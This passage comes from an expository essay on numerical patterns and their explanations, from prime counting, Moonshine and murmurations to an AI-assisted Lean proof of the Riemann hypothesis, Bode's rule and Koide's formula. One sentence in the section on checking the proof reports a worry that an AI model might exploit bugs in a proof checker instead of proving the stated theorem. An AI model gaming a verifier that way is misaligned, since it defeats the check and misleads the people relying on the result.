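Onsager's solution gave theorists a known answer to test their ideas against, as Widom and Fisher did with the scaling relations. Wilson had promised himself as a graduate student that he would work through the solution. When he did, in the summer of 1966, he saw that his methods from particle physics should apply, and colleagues told him that Kadanoff had already reached the same idea with his blocks.

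The old theory was correct in the limit of four dimensions, so Wilson could start there and compute small corrections. Fully developed turbulence also involves fluctuations on every scale, and physicists have measured it for as long as they have measured phase changes. In his Nobel lecture, Wilson listed turbulence among the problems that analytic methods had so far failed to solve.

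## How were number patterns found by observation later proved?

Wilson had to learn something about fluctuations in real materials before he could explain the critical exponents. Mathematicians also find patterns by observation, usually in tables of numbers, but a missing experiment or physical idea can't be the reason a pattern there is unexplained. The definition of a prime number, for example, determines how many primes lie below a billion. If nobody can explain a pattern in such counts, mathematicians lack a mathematical idea, a language or a proof, or nobody has looked at the numbers in the right way.

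### Counting primes

Primes, the whole numbers above 1 divisible only by 1 and themselves, get rarer as numbers grow. In the early 1790s, the teenage Carl Friedrich Gauss counted them block by block in printed tables and concluded that about one in every log n numbers near n is prime, where log is the natural logarithm. Near ten million, that is about six in every hundred, but only on average. The hundred numbers just below ten million contain nine primes, and the hundred just above contain two.

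If the density of primes near t is 1/log t, then π(x), the number of primes up to x, should be close to the *logarithmic integral*:

Li(x) = ∫₂^x dt/log t

A cruder estimate is x/log x.

| x | π(x) | x/log x | Li(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10³ | 168 | 145 | 177 |
| 10⁶ | 78,498 | 72,382 | 78,627 |
| 10⁹ | 50,847,534 | 48,254,942 | 50,849,234 |
| 10¹² | 37,607,912,018 | 36,191,206,825 | 37,607,950,280 |

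In the last row, x/log x is almost 4 percent too low, while Li(x) is wrong by one part in a million. The *prime number theorem* is the statement that the ratio of π(x) to either estimate tends to 1 as x grows. Around 1850 Pafnuty Chebyshev proved that for large x the ratio of π(x) to x/log x stays between 0.92 and 1.11, but he could not prove that the ratio has a limit.

Bernhard Riemann found the way forward in 1859, using a function that Leonhard Euler had studied:

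ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + … = Π 1/(1 − p^(−s))

The product runs over all primes p. It equals the sum because every whole number is a product of primes in exactly one way. *The Riemann Hypothesis, drawn* (Dunn, 2026) explains that because the product uses only primes, facts about ζ tell us about the primes, even though the sum is written without them.

Euler had used real values of s. Riemann let s be a complex number and extended ζ to every value except s = 1, where it is infinite. He then related the primes to the *zeros* of ζ, the values of s where it equals 0. In the form that Hans von Mangoldt proved in 1895, the relation is

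ψ(x) = x − Σ x^ρ/ρ − log 2π − ½·log(1 − 1/x²)

Here ψ(x) counts the primes and their powers up to x, giving each power of p the weight log p. The sum runs over the zeros ρ = σ + iγ with σ between 0 and 1. The main term, x, corresponds to Gauss's estimate. Each pair of zeros σ ± iγ adds a wave whose height grows like x^σ. A wave with σ = 1 would grow as fast as the main term, so the density of the primes would never approach Gauss's estimate.

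In 1896 Jacques Hadamard and Charles-Jean de la Vallée Poussin independently proved that no zero has σ = 1. Suppose that ζ were zero at 1 + it. The numbers p^(−it) lie on a circle of radius 1 in the complex plane, and they would have to lie close to −1 for most primes. Their squares, p^(−2it), would then lie close to 1, which would make ζ infinite at 1 + 2it. But ζ is infinite only at s = 1. Franz Mertens made the argument very short by noticing that 3 + 4cos θ + cos 2θ = 2(1 + cos θ)² is never negative, which gives, for σ > 1,

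|ζ(σ)³ · ζ(σ + it)⁴ · ζ(σ + 2it)| ≥ 1

As σ approaches 1, the first factor grows like 1/(σ − 1)³. A zero at 1 + it would make the second factor shrink at least as fast as (σ − 1)⁴, so the product would tend to 0, which contradicts the inequality.

Mathematicians first proved the prime number theorem about a century after Gauss's count. They developed most of complex analysis during that century, and it contributed much to the first proofs. In 1949, Atle Selberg and Paul Erdős showed that complex analysis was not necessary by proving the theorem without any complex functions.

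The tables also suggested a false pattern, that Li(x) is always larger than π(x). This holds in every row above and in every longer table anyone has made, but John Littlewood proved in 1914 that the order reverses infinitely often. The first reversal comes somewhere below about 1.4 × 10³¹⁶, a number far too large for any count of primes to reach.

### 196,884 = 196,883 + 1

In 1978 John McKay noticed that a number from one branch of mathematics was one more than a number from another. The first, 196,884, is a coefficient of the *j-function*, which number theorists had studied since the nineteenth century:

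j(τ) = 1/q + 744 + 196,884q + 21,493,760q² + 864,299,970q³ + …, with q = e^(2πiτ)

This function does not change when τ becomes τ + 1 or −1/τ. The other number comes from the *Monster*, a group of about 8 × 10⁵³ symmetries whose existence mathematicians suspected but had not yet proved. The smallest space on which the Monster can act nontrivially has 196,883 dimensions.

A single near-match between six-digit numbers could be an accident. John Thompson found that the next coefficients also fit:

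21,493,760 = 21,296,876 + 196,883 + 1

864,299,970 = 842,609,326 + 21,296,876 + 2 × 196,883 + 2 × 1

The numbers on the right are the dimensions of the smallest spaces on which the Monster acts and which do not split into smaller ones. This evidence is still fairly weak, because by adding enough ones we can reach any number. Thompson therefore proposed a better test. Suppose that the coefficients are the dimensions of an infinite series of spaces V₁, V₂, V₃ and so on, all with Monster symmetry. Each element g of the Monster then acts on each space as a matrix, and the *trace* of that matrix, the sum of its diagonal entries, gives a new series:

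T_g(τ) = 1/q + Σ tr(g on V_n)·qⁿ

If g does nothing, its trace is the dimension and T_g is the j-function without its constant term, 744. Every other g gives numbers that nobody had used to find the pattern.

John Conway and Simon Norton calculated these series, of which 171 are different, and in 1979 conjectured what all of them are. They predicted that each has its own group of symmetries, like those of the j-function, and is the basic function for that group, meaning that every other function with the same symmetries is a ratio of polynomials in it. Number theorists say such groups have *genus zero*. Conway and Norton called the conjectures "Monstrous Moonshine", moonshine being another word for nonsense.

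Igor Frenkel, James Lepowsky and Arne Meurman built the infinite series of spaces in the 1980s, using operators that physicists had introduced in string theory. In 1986 Richard Borcherds wrote down the general rules for such objects, which he named *vertex algebras*. In a vertex algebra, any two elements have one product for each integer, and the rules relate these products to one another.

Borcherds used another theorem from string theory to turn the Monster's vertex algebra into an infinite-dimensional algebra of a better-understood kind. If c(n) is the coefficient of qⁿ in the j-function without the 744, and J is that function written as a series, this algebra gives the identity

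J(p) − J(q) = (1/p)·Π (1 − p^m·qⁿ)^c(mn)

where p and q are now two separate variables and the product runs over all whole numbers m > 0 and n. Comparing terms on the two sides gives relations between coefficients. One of them is

c(4) = c(3) + c(1)·(c(1) − 1)/2 = 864,299,970 + 19,381,556,286 = 20,245,856,256

which is correct. Similar relations hold for every T_g, and also for the functions that Conway and Norton had named. A few coefficients determine all the rest, so Borcherds only had to check that the first few agreed. He published the proof in 1992, 14 years after McKay's remark.

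Moonshine is a good example of how much a missing formalism can matter. Nobody could have written the proof with the mathematics of 1978, because it needed vertex algebras, which mathematicians and physicists later used for many other problems. However, physicists had already invented several parts of the formalism.

The proof also didn't explain the genus-zero property, because comparing the first few coefficients shows only that the two lists of functions agree. Terry Gannon called this a conceptual gap. In 1997 he and Chris Cummins partly filled it by showing that relations of this kind lead to genus zero in general. Many years after Borcherds's proof, Conway still said that he would like to know before he died why the Monster exists.

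In 2010 three physicists, Tohru Eguchi, Hirosi Ooguri and Yuji Tachikawa, noticed a similar match between a function from string theory and a much smaller group, M₂₄. Gannon proved that a suitable series of spaces exists, but he did not construct a natural object with these symmetries. For the Monster, by contrast, Frenkel, Lepowsky and Meurman had built the object before Borcherds found his proof.

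### Murmurations

Machine learning helped to reveal the next pattern. An *elliptic curve* is an equation such as y² = x³ − x + 1. Its *rank* measures how plentiful its solutions in fractions are. Rank 0 means that there are only finitely many. For each prime p one can also count solutions in the numbers 0 to p − 1, with arithmetic that wraps round at p. For this curve and p = 5 there are seven, and by convention one adds a point at infinity, which makes eight. Number theorists record the result as

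a_p = p + 1 − (number of points)

so here a₅ = 6 − 8 = −2.

Yang-Hui He, Kyu-Hwan Lee and Thomas Oliver found that standard machine-learning programs could predict a curve's rank very well from a list of its a_p. In 2022 their collaborator Alexey Pozdnyakov, then an undergraduate, tried to find out why. He took all the curves of a given rank whose *conductor* N, a measure of a curve's complexity, lay in a range such as 7,500 to 10,000. Then he plotted their average a_p against p.

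The averages formed waves, and those for rank 0 and rank 1 were nearly mirror images. Number theorists had expected some difference, since curves of higher rank tend to have more points for small primes and therefore more negative a_p, but nobody had expected oscillations. The discoverers named the waves *murmurations*, after the shapes that flocks of starlings make. Andrew Sutherland then showed that the waves keep the same shape for much larger conductors when they are plotted against p/N.

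Nina Zubrilina proved a version of the pattern in 2023. She worked with *modular forms* of weight 2, a larger family of functions that have coefficients a_p of the same kind. Every elliptic curve has a matching modular form, but most of these forms match no elliptic curve. Each form has a sign ε, equal to +1 or −1, which should be +1 for even rank and −1 for odd rank. With y = p/N, Zubrilina showed that the average of ε·a_p over forms with N in a suitable range approaches

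M(y) = D·[A√y + B·Σ c(r)·√(4y − r²) − πy]

where A, B and D are constants, r runs over the whole numbers from 1 to 2√y, and c(r) depends only on the primes that divide r.

This formula explains the shape of the waves. A new square-root term enters whenever y = p/N passes r²/4 for a positive integer r, so the graph has kinks at 1/4, 1, 9/4 and so on. Zubrilina derived it using a trace formula from the 1950s, which turns the sum of the coefficients into a sum of other well-studied numbers that are easier to average. The proof came about a year after the pattern was observed. Mathematicians already had the tools for decades before that, but nobody had thought to plot these averages.

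Other mathematicians soon found murmurations beyond elliptic curves. Jonathan Bober, Andrew Booker, Min Lee and David Lowry-Duda proved a version for modular forms of growing weight, assuming a generalised form of the Riemann hypothesis. Lee, Oliver and Pozdnyakov did similar work for Dirichlet characters, which are simpler. Elliptic curves are harder because they are so rare among modular forms. In 2025, Will Sawin and Sutherland ordered the curves differently and conjectured a formula for their murmurations. The formula fitted the data well, and they supported it with a theorem about a related average.

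### The Riemann hypothesis

The 1896 proofs needed only σ < 1 for every zero. Riemann had guessed much more, namely that σ = 1/2 for every zero in the strip between 0 and 1. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Riemann's explanation that he had set the proof aside "after some fleeting vain attempts". The zeros come in pairs placed symmetrically about the line σ = 1/2, so the error in Gauss's estimate is as small as it can be if all of them lie on it. In that case, for x of at least 2,657,

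|π(x) − Li(x)| < √x·log x/(8π), up to a correction of about 1

For x = 10¹² the bound is about 1.1 million, and the actual difference is 38,262.

Trudgian's *Verifying the Riemann hypothesis to a new height* reports a record check that he and Dave Platt made, confirming the hypothesis for every zero up to height γ = 3 × 10¹², more than twelve trillion zeros. Littlewood's theorem shows why number theorists still wanted a proof. In the meantime they used the unproved hypothesis much as physicists used the replica method. *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026) mentions hundreds of results that begin with "If the Riemann hypothesis is true".

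In August 2026 Anthropic's model Claude increased the proportion of zeros proved to be on the line. James Maynard told Scientific American that no existing approach offered a path to the full hypothesis. In October OpenAI published an AI proof that every zero lies within 3/8 of the line. According to Zador's *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, Terence Tao said that month that the problem needed something beyond the AI of the time, and guessed that humans and AIs together might make further progress around 2050.

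On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found by working with Claude. The proof also covers the hypothesis's generalisation to Dirichlet L-functions, which are functions related to ζ that describe primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15. He released it as about 17 million lines of code in the proof language Lean, without a paper.

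The argument builds on Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement about curves in arithmetic that wraps around at a prime. To show that a curve has few points, Stepanov constructed a function of degree d that vanishes m times at each point. Such a function can vanish at most d times in total, counting repeats, so there are at most d/m points. The method needs a large m. For a function to vanish many times at a point, its derivatives must vanish there too, but whole numbers have no obvious derivatives. Alpöge and Claude imitated repeated vanishing with a chain of *theta lifts*, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another with a different group of symmetries. For a sum over primes up to X, Claude proposed a chain of length √X.

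### Checking 17 million lines

The Lean community established in one day that the proof is correct. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) describes four checks. Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Lean's standard library. Dozens of people compiled the code, two independent tools confirmed that it proves exactly that statement, and several separately written programs checked the logic. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) adds that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms.

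One checker was not enough, according to *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026), because AI models had become very good at finding bugs in these programs during 2026, and some people worried that a model might exploit a bug instead of proving what it was asked to prove. Breitner had just written a checker that comes with a proof, relative to set theory, that it cannot accept a false theorem.

TheHigherGeometer (2026) reported another Lean project from the same month, which checked the hypothesis up to height 10⁸, covering about 250 million zeros. The check took 66 million lines of code, nearly four times as many as the proof for all infinitely many zeros.

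### Proofs that certify and proofs that explain

A proof *certifies* a statement if every step can be checked. It also *explains* the statement if it shows readers why the statement holds and they can use the reason elsewhere. The 1896 argument does both, because it shows how the primes would have to behave to produce a zero at σ = 1, and why they can't. Panchenko made a similar distinction when he wrote that the first proof of Parisi's formula left the clusters unexplained.

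At first the Riemann proof showed that the theorem was true but didn't explain why. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes the number theorist Kevin Buzzard as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true". Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that experts could not understand Alpöge's short sketch of the argument, and that one of them thought the Lean code was the only reason to take it seriously.

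De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that mathematicians value proofs because people can understand them, share them and check them without trusting anyone. They are right that the code didn't offer this, but "empty" is an overstatement, because the hundreds of results that assumed the hypothesis for ζ no longer need the assumption, whether or not anyone understands the proof. Aaronson thinks that mathematicians will be satisfied only once they can reconstruct the ideas themselves, and that this will probably take years.

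A computer can also check a proof without confirming the written explanation published with it. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, summarises a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen about the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for a smoothly flowing fluid can break down. OpenAI had announced a solution in September 2026 with both a written proof and a Lean proof. Their paper shows that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one.

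Some results are better explained than others. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) ranked three AI-assisted results on the day of Alpöge's release by how well people had "digested" them. The best digested was a readable proof that the equations for a fluid without friction can break down. The second was a proof of the same thing for a fluid with friction. Its strategy was clear, but its text still needed work. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster had found an approximate solution numerically and then proved that an exact one lies nearby, as Lanford did for Feigenbaum's constant. The Riemann proof was the least digested.

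### Did it take new mathematics?

In March 2026 Tao expected a problem like the Riemann hypothesis to need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between previously unconnected areas. Zador, who is not a mathematician, writes that mathematicians have so far seen no sign that the proof required a new type of mathematics. Tao's first impression was that the proof uses the full power of modern work on the *Langlands program*, a set of conjectures and theorems that link number theory to highly symmetric functions. Torres cites Filippo Nuccio, who described the proof as drawing on most of the number theory of the last 50 years.

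The code supports this. *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* (Jay, 2026) reports that the final argument takes up only 6.6 percent of the code. The rest builds the tools, many of which belong to established theories that Lean's library did not yet contain. If the early readings are right, Riemann lacked a great deal of the necessary mathematics in 1859, but nearly all of it was in print by 2026. A new connection is still a plausible answer to what was missing, because Stepanov's method and theta lifts already existed but the chain joining them was apparently new. The Lean and Mathlib communities also wrote of new ideas that still need explaining.

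Mathematicians immediately began working on an explanation. Within two days Michael Rubinstein had written a 265-page draft guide with the help of three AI systems. It reduces the hypothesis to thirteen unproved statements in classical language. On 25 November Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a rewritten Lean proof of about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5 percent of the original length. Volunteers had removed only about 8 percent of the original by deleting unused code.

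First proofs are often much longer than they need to be. Donald Newman gave the shortest well-known proof of the prime number theorem in 1980, 84 years after the first. Tao said in a lecture in the summer of 2026 that mathematicians should care less about who proves a result first and more about giving each result "its right proof rather than its first proof". In *If math is more than proof*, Sanderson (2026) wants universities to give academic credit for what he calls motivated explanations, as they have long done for proofs of open problems.

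## Which accurate formulas turned out to be accidents or remain unexplained?

Littlewood proved that a pattern in the prime tables eventually breaks, but no comparable proof is available for a pattern in measurements. A formula that fits measurements may be an accident, or it may have an explanation that nobody has found yet.

### Bode's rule

In 1766 Johann Daniel Titius added a remark about the distances of the planets to a book he was translating, and the astronomer Johann Elert Bode repeated it in 1772. In modern form the rule is

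a = 0.4 + 0.3·2ⁿ

where a is a planet's distance from the Sun in astronomical units (AU), the Earth's distance being 1.

| Body | n | Rule (AU) | Actual (AU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | −∞ | 0.4 | 0.39 |
| Venus | 0 | 0.7 | 0.72 |
| Earth | 1 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Mars | 2 | 1.6 | 1.52 |
| Ceres (found 1801) | 3 | 2.8 | 2.77 |
| Jupiter | 4 | 5.2 | 5.20 |
| Saturn | 5 | 10.0 | 9.58 |
| Uranus (found 1781) | 6 | 19.6 | 19.2 |
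| Neptune (found 1846) | 7 | 38.8 | 30.1 |

The rule fits Mercury only with n = −∞, because n = −1 would put it at 0.55 AU. Also, none of the six planets Bode knew matched n = 3. Then William Herschel discovered Uranus almost exactly where the rule put the next planet, and Bode urged astronomers to look for the missing planet at n = 3. Giuseppe Piazzi found Ceres, the largest asteroid, at the right distance. The rule failed with Neptune, which is 8.7 AU closer to the Sun than the rule predicts.

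The two successes were less impressive than they looked. Each planet known in 1772 after Mercury was between 1.4 and 3.4 times as far from the Sun as the next planet in. If Uranus could have been anywhere in that range beyond Saturn, a guess had about one chance in 20 of coming within 2 percent of its actual distance. Kepler had already proposed a planet between Mars and Jupiter in 1596, and anyone who placed Ceres at the geometric mean of their distances would have got √(1.52 × 5.20) = 2.81 astronomical units.

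### How regular are random planets?

Statisticians have disagreed about how to test the rule. Hayes and Tremaine (1997), in *Fitting random stable solar systems to Titius-Bode laws*, recount that I. J. Good calculated odds of between 300 and 700 to 1 in favour of a real law in 1969. Two years later Bradley Efron got odds of only 8 to 5. Their results differed because they defined chance differently. Good compared the planets with distances scattered at random on a logarithmic scale, while Efron used random distances whose gaps grow outwards, as nearly all the real gaps do.

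Hayes and Tremaine placed nine planets at random between 0.2 and 50 AU and discarded any system in which two planets were too close together to be stable. They kept 4,096 systems for each version of this stability condition and fitted the planets' distances in each system with a + b·cⁱ, where i numbers the planets and a, b and c are free. Between 15 and 70 percent of the random systems fitted better than the solar system, depending on the version.

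If each planet's orbit has a clear zone on either side, with a width that is a fixed fraction V of the planet's distance from the Sun, then the distances of tightly packed planets grow by a factor of (1 + V)/(1 − V) from one planet to the next. With V = 1/3, each distance is double the last. Looser packing gives a rougher version of the same pattern.

*The reliability of the Titius-Bode relation* (2020) compared planets around other stars with 900 artificial systems and concluded that the real spacings are not random. This agrees with Hayes and Tremaine, since stability would make the spacings regular without any law of doubling. The pattern in other systems is looser than Bode's rule. *Evolution of Mean Orbital Spacing in Planetary and Satellite Systems* (2026) describes roughly geometric spacing among planets and moons, with a different ratio in each system. Neighbouring gaps within a system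 tend to be alike. *Secular Perturbations from Exterior Giants Strongly Influence Gap Complexity* (2024) uses a survey in which the period ratio of one neighbouring pair of planets, divided by that of the next pair inward, was 1.03 ± 0.27.

The looser version has also been tested. In 2013 Timothy Bovaird and Charles Lineweaver assumed a constant ratio of periods within each system and predicted 141 undiscovered planets. *Testing the Titius-Bode law predictions for Kepler multi-planet systems* (Huang and Bakos, 2014) describes a search for 97 of them in data from the Kepler space telescope, which detects planets that pass in front of their stars. Huang and Bakos estimated that if all 97 existed, about 33 would pass in front of their stars, though some of those would be too small to detect. They found five planets near the predicted periods and one more that nobody had predicted. Bovaird and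 Lineweaver's follow-up, *Using the Inclinations of Kepler Systems to Prioritize New Titius-Bode-Based Exoplanet Predictions* (2014), counts the five as confirmations. Huang and Bakos called the method's predictive power questionable. That seems fairer, especially as some predictions were very loose, such as a period of 6.8 days, give or take 3.

### Good fits from searching

Hayes and Tremaine also allowed their random systems the same exceptions that astronomers had allowed ours. Each system could have one empty slot and leave out up to three planets, which gave 260 possible fits, and they kept the best one. Our solar system, with a gap after Mars and without Mercury, Neptune and Pluto, now fit clearly better than the average random system. They attributed this to history, since astronomers had devised those exceptions to suit our planets.

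A smaller example shows how quickly a search produces chance matches. There are 127 fractions between 0 and 1 with denominators up to 20, such as 7/16 and 11/19. Numbers within 0.001 of one of them make up 127 × 0.002, or about 25 percent, of that range, so a number picked at random has about a one in four chance of matching a fraction this closely. If it doesn't, one can try its square, its square root, its cube and so on. After ten attempts, the chance of at least one match is roughly 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or 94 percent. Anyone who is then shown only the successful formula cannot tell how many others failed.

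The number of attempts matters as much as how closely the formula matches, but people rarely record how many they made. They may not notice that they are searching, because each new exception or change of variable looks like a refinement of a single idea. In *Mendeléeff, Bode, and precognition*, a statistician recalls fitting Bode-like formulas to short sequences of numbers and finding that some fitted very well.

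### Koide's formula

The electron has two heavier, short-lived relatives, the muon and the tau. Current theory does not predict any of their masses. At the end of 1981 the physicist Yoshio Koide found that the measured values nearly satisfy

K = (m_e + m_μ + m_τ)/(√m_e + √m_μ + √m_τ)² = 2/3

K would be 1/3 if the three masses were equal and close to 1 if one of them dwarfed the others, so 2/3 is exactly halfway. In units of MeV, the masses are 0.510999, 105.6584 and 1776.93 ± 0.09, which gives

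K = 1883.099/(0.71484 + 10.27903 + 42.15365)² = 0.666664

with an uncertainty of about 0.000005.

The tau's mass was much less certain in 1981. If K is exactly 2/3, the other two masses determine it. Write A for √m_e + √m_μ and S for m_e + m_μ. Solving the quadratic equation gives

√m_τ = 2A + √(6A² − 3S) = 42.1541

so m_τ should be 1776.97 MeV. Koide (2018), in *What Physics Does The Charged Lepton Mass Relation Tell Us?*, gives the value measured at the time as 1784.2 ± 3.2, more than two standard deviations higher. According to Rivero and Gsponer (2008), in *The strange formula of Dr. Koide*, he responded in January 1983 with a version that had an extra correction term to fit the measurement.

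Later measurements of the tau mass removed the need for his correction. *Overview of tau lepton physics at a super tau-charm facility* (2026) reports that the BES experiment measured the mass as 1776.9 MeV in the 1990s, with an error of about half an MeV, from just 14 collision events. *Measurement of the τ-lepton mass with the Belle II experiment* (2023) found 1777.09 ± 0.14 MeV. Both agree with the original prediction, and the correction term is now zero within the errors.

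This match is hard to dismiss as the product of a search, because the formula didn't fit when Koide proposed it. Suppose that the true mass could have been anywhere within 10 MeV of the old measurement. A wrong formula whose prediction fell in that range then had about one chance in 100 of coming within 0.1 MeV. But Koide's wasn't the only prediction. Rivero and Gsponer describe a formula that Asim Barut had published in 1979,

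m_N = m_e·[1 + (3/2)·137·(1⁴ + 2⁴ + … + N⁴)]

where the electron is N = 0 and 137 is the approximate inverse of the constant that sets the strength of electric forces. For N = 2 it gives about 1786 MeV. In 1982 the data favoured Barut.

Physicists have two further reasons for doubt. The first is that in quantum theory, the effective mass of a charged particle depends on the energy at which it is measured, and a relation derived from a deeper theory would normally hold between masses at the same high energy. Strumia (2026), in *A Texture of Leptons for the Koide and Alikhanov relations*, notes that K then differs from 2/3 by about 0.2 percent. The formula is very accurate only for the masses as measured in isolation, which Koide calls a serious theoretical problem. In 2009 Yukinari Sumino proposed new forces that would cancel the difference. Koide pointed out serious defects in that model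 and helped to modify it, but nobody has detected the forces. The second reason is that Koide derived the formula from a model in which electrons and quarks are made of smaller particles, and experiments have since ruled out the model's other predictions.

The match could still be chance. If K were equally likely to fall anywhere between 1/3 and 1, it would land within 0.00001 of 2/3 about three times in 100,000, so one would have to try over 20,000 formulas to have an even chance of such a match. But nobody knows how likely different sets of masses are, so *A minimization theorem for the Koide ratio and its Standard Model calibration* (Hübner, 2026) gives no probability. It does count trials for a related coincidence. Adding a fourth particle to three with K = 2/3 can lower the ratio to 2/5 at best, and adding the charm quark gives 0.4000025. This result is less remarkable than it looks,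 because it ranked 33rd among 12,720 comparable combinations of known particles.

Strumia constructed tables of numbers from which Koide's relation and a similar one for neutrinos both follow. He chose one of the tables from a few thousand candidates, using ChatGPT and Claude to help explore the options, and he says that an explanation remains to be found.

### Whole-number atomic weights

In 1815 William Prout noticed that the known atomic weights seemed to be whole multiples of hydrogen's. The next year he suggested that every atom is a cluster of hydrogen atoms. But better measurements put chlorine's atomic weight at about 35.5, and more careful work did not bring it to 35 or 36.

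But too many of the other elements were close to whole numbers. In 1901 the physicist Robert Strutt put the odds of this happening by chance at no better than one in 1,000. Chlorine turned out to be a mixture. Frederick Soddy proposed in 1913 that atoms of one element can have different weights, and by 1920 Francis Aston had separated chlorine into two such *isotopes*, of weights 35 and 37. About 75.8 percent of chlorine atoms are the lighter kind, so the average is

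0.758 × 35 + 0.242 × 37 = 35.5

The whole numbers are the counts of protons and neutrons in the nucleus. James Chadwick discovered the neutron in 1932. Prout's own version was still false, because the lighter chlorine isotope weighs 34.7 times as much as a hydrogen atom rather than 35. Most of the missing 0.3 left as energy when the particles bound together. Better arithmetic would not have helped chemists in 1830, because they had no way to separate atoms that behave alike in chemical reactions.

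### Metabolism and body mass

In the early 1930s Max Kleiber compared the energy that resting animals use and arrived at

B ≈ 70·M^(3/4)

where B is in kilocalories a day and M is body mass in kilograms. A cat with 100 times the mass of a mouse uses about 32 times as much energy. Physiologists had expected an exponent of 2/3, because animals lose heat through their skin, and the area of the skin grows as M^(2/3). That would make the factor 22.

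Geoffrey West, James Brown and Brian Enquist published an explanation of the 3/4 in 1997. Suppose that each blood vessel splits into n smaller ones, again and again, until there are C capillaries, and that capillaries are the same size in every mammal. If the vessels at every level are to reach the whole body, each must be n^(−1/3) times as long as the one it came from. If the total cross-section stays the same at each split, which lets the pulse travel on without being reflected, each radius must be n^(−1/2) times as large. The volume of all the vessels at one level is therefore

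n × (n^(−1/2))² × n^(−1/3) = n^(−1/3)

times the volume of all those at the level above. Most of the blood is then in the largest vessels, and adding up the levels makes the total proportional to C^(4/3). If blood volume is proportional to M, and energy use to the number of capillaries, then B ∝ M^(3/4).

Biologists dispute both the derivation and the exponent. Friction dominates in narrow vessels, so the rule about cross-sections fails there. Van Savage, Eric Deeds and Walter Fontana calculated in 2008 that the theory gives 3/4 only for enormous networks, and about 0.81 for mammals of realistic size. Craig White and Roger Seymour reported in 2003 that the measured exponent for mammals is close to 2/3 after correcting for body temperature and excluding animals such as cattle, which digest almost continuously. In 2010 Tom Kolokotrones and colleagues found that the line on a logarithmic plot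 is curved, in which case no single exponent is right. The exponents 3/4 and 2/3 are hard to tell apart because, between a 20-gram mouse and a 4-tonne elephant, their predictions of energy use differ by a factor of only 2.8, while species of similar size often differ by a factor of two.

### What could people have known at the time?

Four signs might have told a contemporary that Balmer's formula was a better bet than Bode's rule.

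| Formula | Fitted constants | Accuracy at first | New predictions | Other systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balmer | 1 for 4 lines | 1 part in 40,000 | Further hydrogen lines, correct | Nearly the same constant in other elements |
| Bode | 3 and 2 exceptions for 6 planets | 5 percent | Uranus and Ceres correct, Neptune wrong | A different ratio in each |
| Koide | None for 3 masses | Tau mass off by 0.4 percent | Tau mass, correct | Quarks, only after changes |
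| Prout | None | Chlorine off by half a unit | New weights, mostly near whole numbers | Does not apply |
| Kleiber | 2 for many species | Wide scatter | Other species, roughly correct | Disputed |

Counting the fitted constants distinguishes Balmer's formula from Bode's law well. Balmer fitted one constant, which left three of his four lines as tests. Bode had three numbers and two exceptions for six planets, which left very little to test. But a formula with no fitted constants can still be an accident. In 1951 Friedrich Lenz pointed out that 6π⁵ is 1836.12, and that the proton was measured to be 1836.12 ± 0.05 times as heavy as the electron. The measured ratio is now 1836.1527 and 6π⁵ is 1836.1181, so they don't match.

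A formula's precision is most informative when compared with the measurement error. Balmer's formula was about as accurate as the wavelengths he had. Bode's rule was off by 5 percent for the distance of Mars, which astronomers knew far more precisely than that, so they could see from the start that the rule was at best approximate. But strictly requiring formulas to agree with the data within measurement error would have ruled out Prout's idea, which was largely right, as well as Koide's formula in 1982.

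People tend to trust a formula most when it makes correct new predictions, and for 65 years such predictions supported Bode's law. But a correct prediction is weaker evidence if a wrong formula could easily have made it. A wrong formula had a one-in-20 chance of predicting Uranus's distance, whereas Balmer's formula matched a whole series of lines he had not known about, each to within a small fraction of a percent.

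Checking whether the pattern extended to other systems best separated the spectral formula from the planetary one. Rydberg found nearly the same constant in one element after another, while each family of moons or planets has its own spacing. The test is imperfect, though. Balmer's own guess at a more general law was wrong, and the exponent in Kleiber's law is still uncertain, even though the law covers animals from mice to elephants.

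Koide's formula is hard to test in this way because there are only three particles of the right kind. Physicists have tried quarks instead. *New sum rules of the Koide type* (2026) gets 2/3 for three quarks by using the reciprocals of their masses, but each such change must be counted as another attempt at a match. Measuring the tau's mass more precisely would be a cleaner test. Two rival formulas also fit today's value to within one and a half standard deviations. *Predicting the tauon mass* (2008) gives 1776.80 MeV, from a formula proposed in 1992, and *Empirical Relationships among Lepton and Quark Masses* gives 1776.81 MeV. Koide's prediction is about 0.16 MeV higher than either, so a measurement accurate to 0.05 MeV would rule out Koide's formula, its two rivals, or all three.

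## How long did the gaps last, and what closed them?

Koide's formula has had no explanation for 45 years. Superconductivity went unexplained for about as long, and Kepler's laws for longer, until Newton explained them. Comparing such gaps requires a rule for dating them, because most have more than one plausible start or end.

### Dating a gap

A workable rule is to measure each gap from the publication of the formula to the publication of its explanation, even if other experts took years to accept the explanation. For a mathematical pattern, or a method that lacked only a justification, the gap ends with the first correct proof. Gauss and Feigenbaum did not publish straight away, so their gaps start at the discovery.

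By this rule, the gap for Balmer's formula lasted 28 years, from 1885 to Bohr's paper of 1913. But Bohr was wrong about how the electron moves. If the gap ends only with the theory that physicists still use, it lasted 41 years, until 1926.

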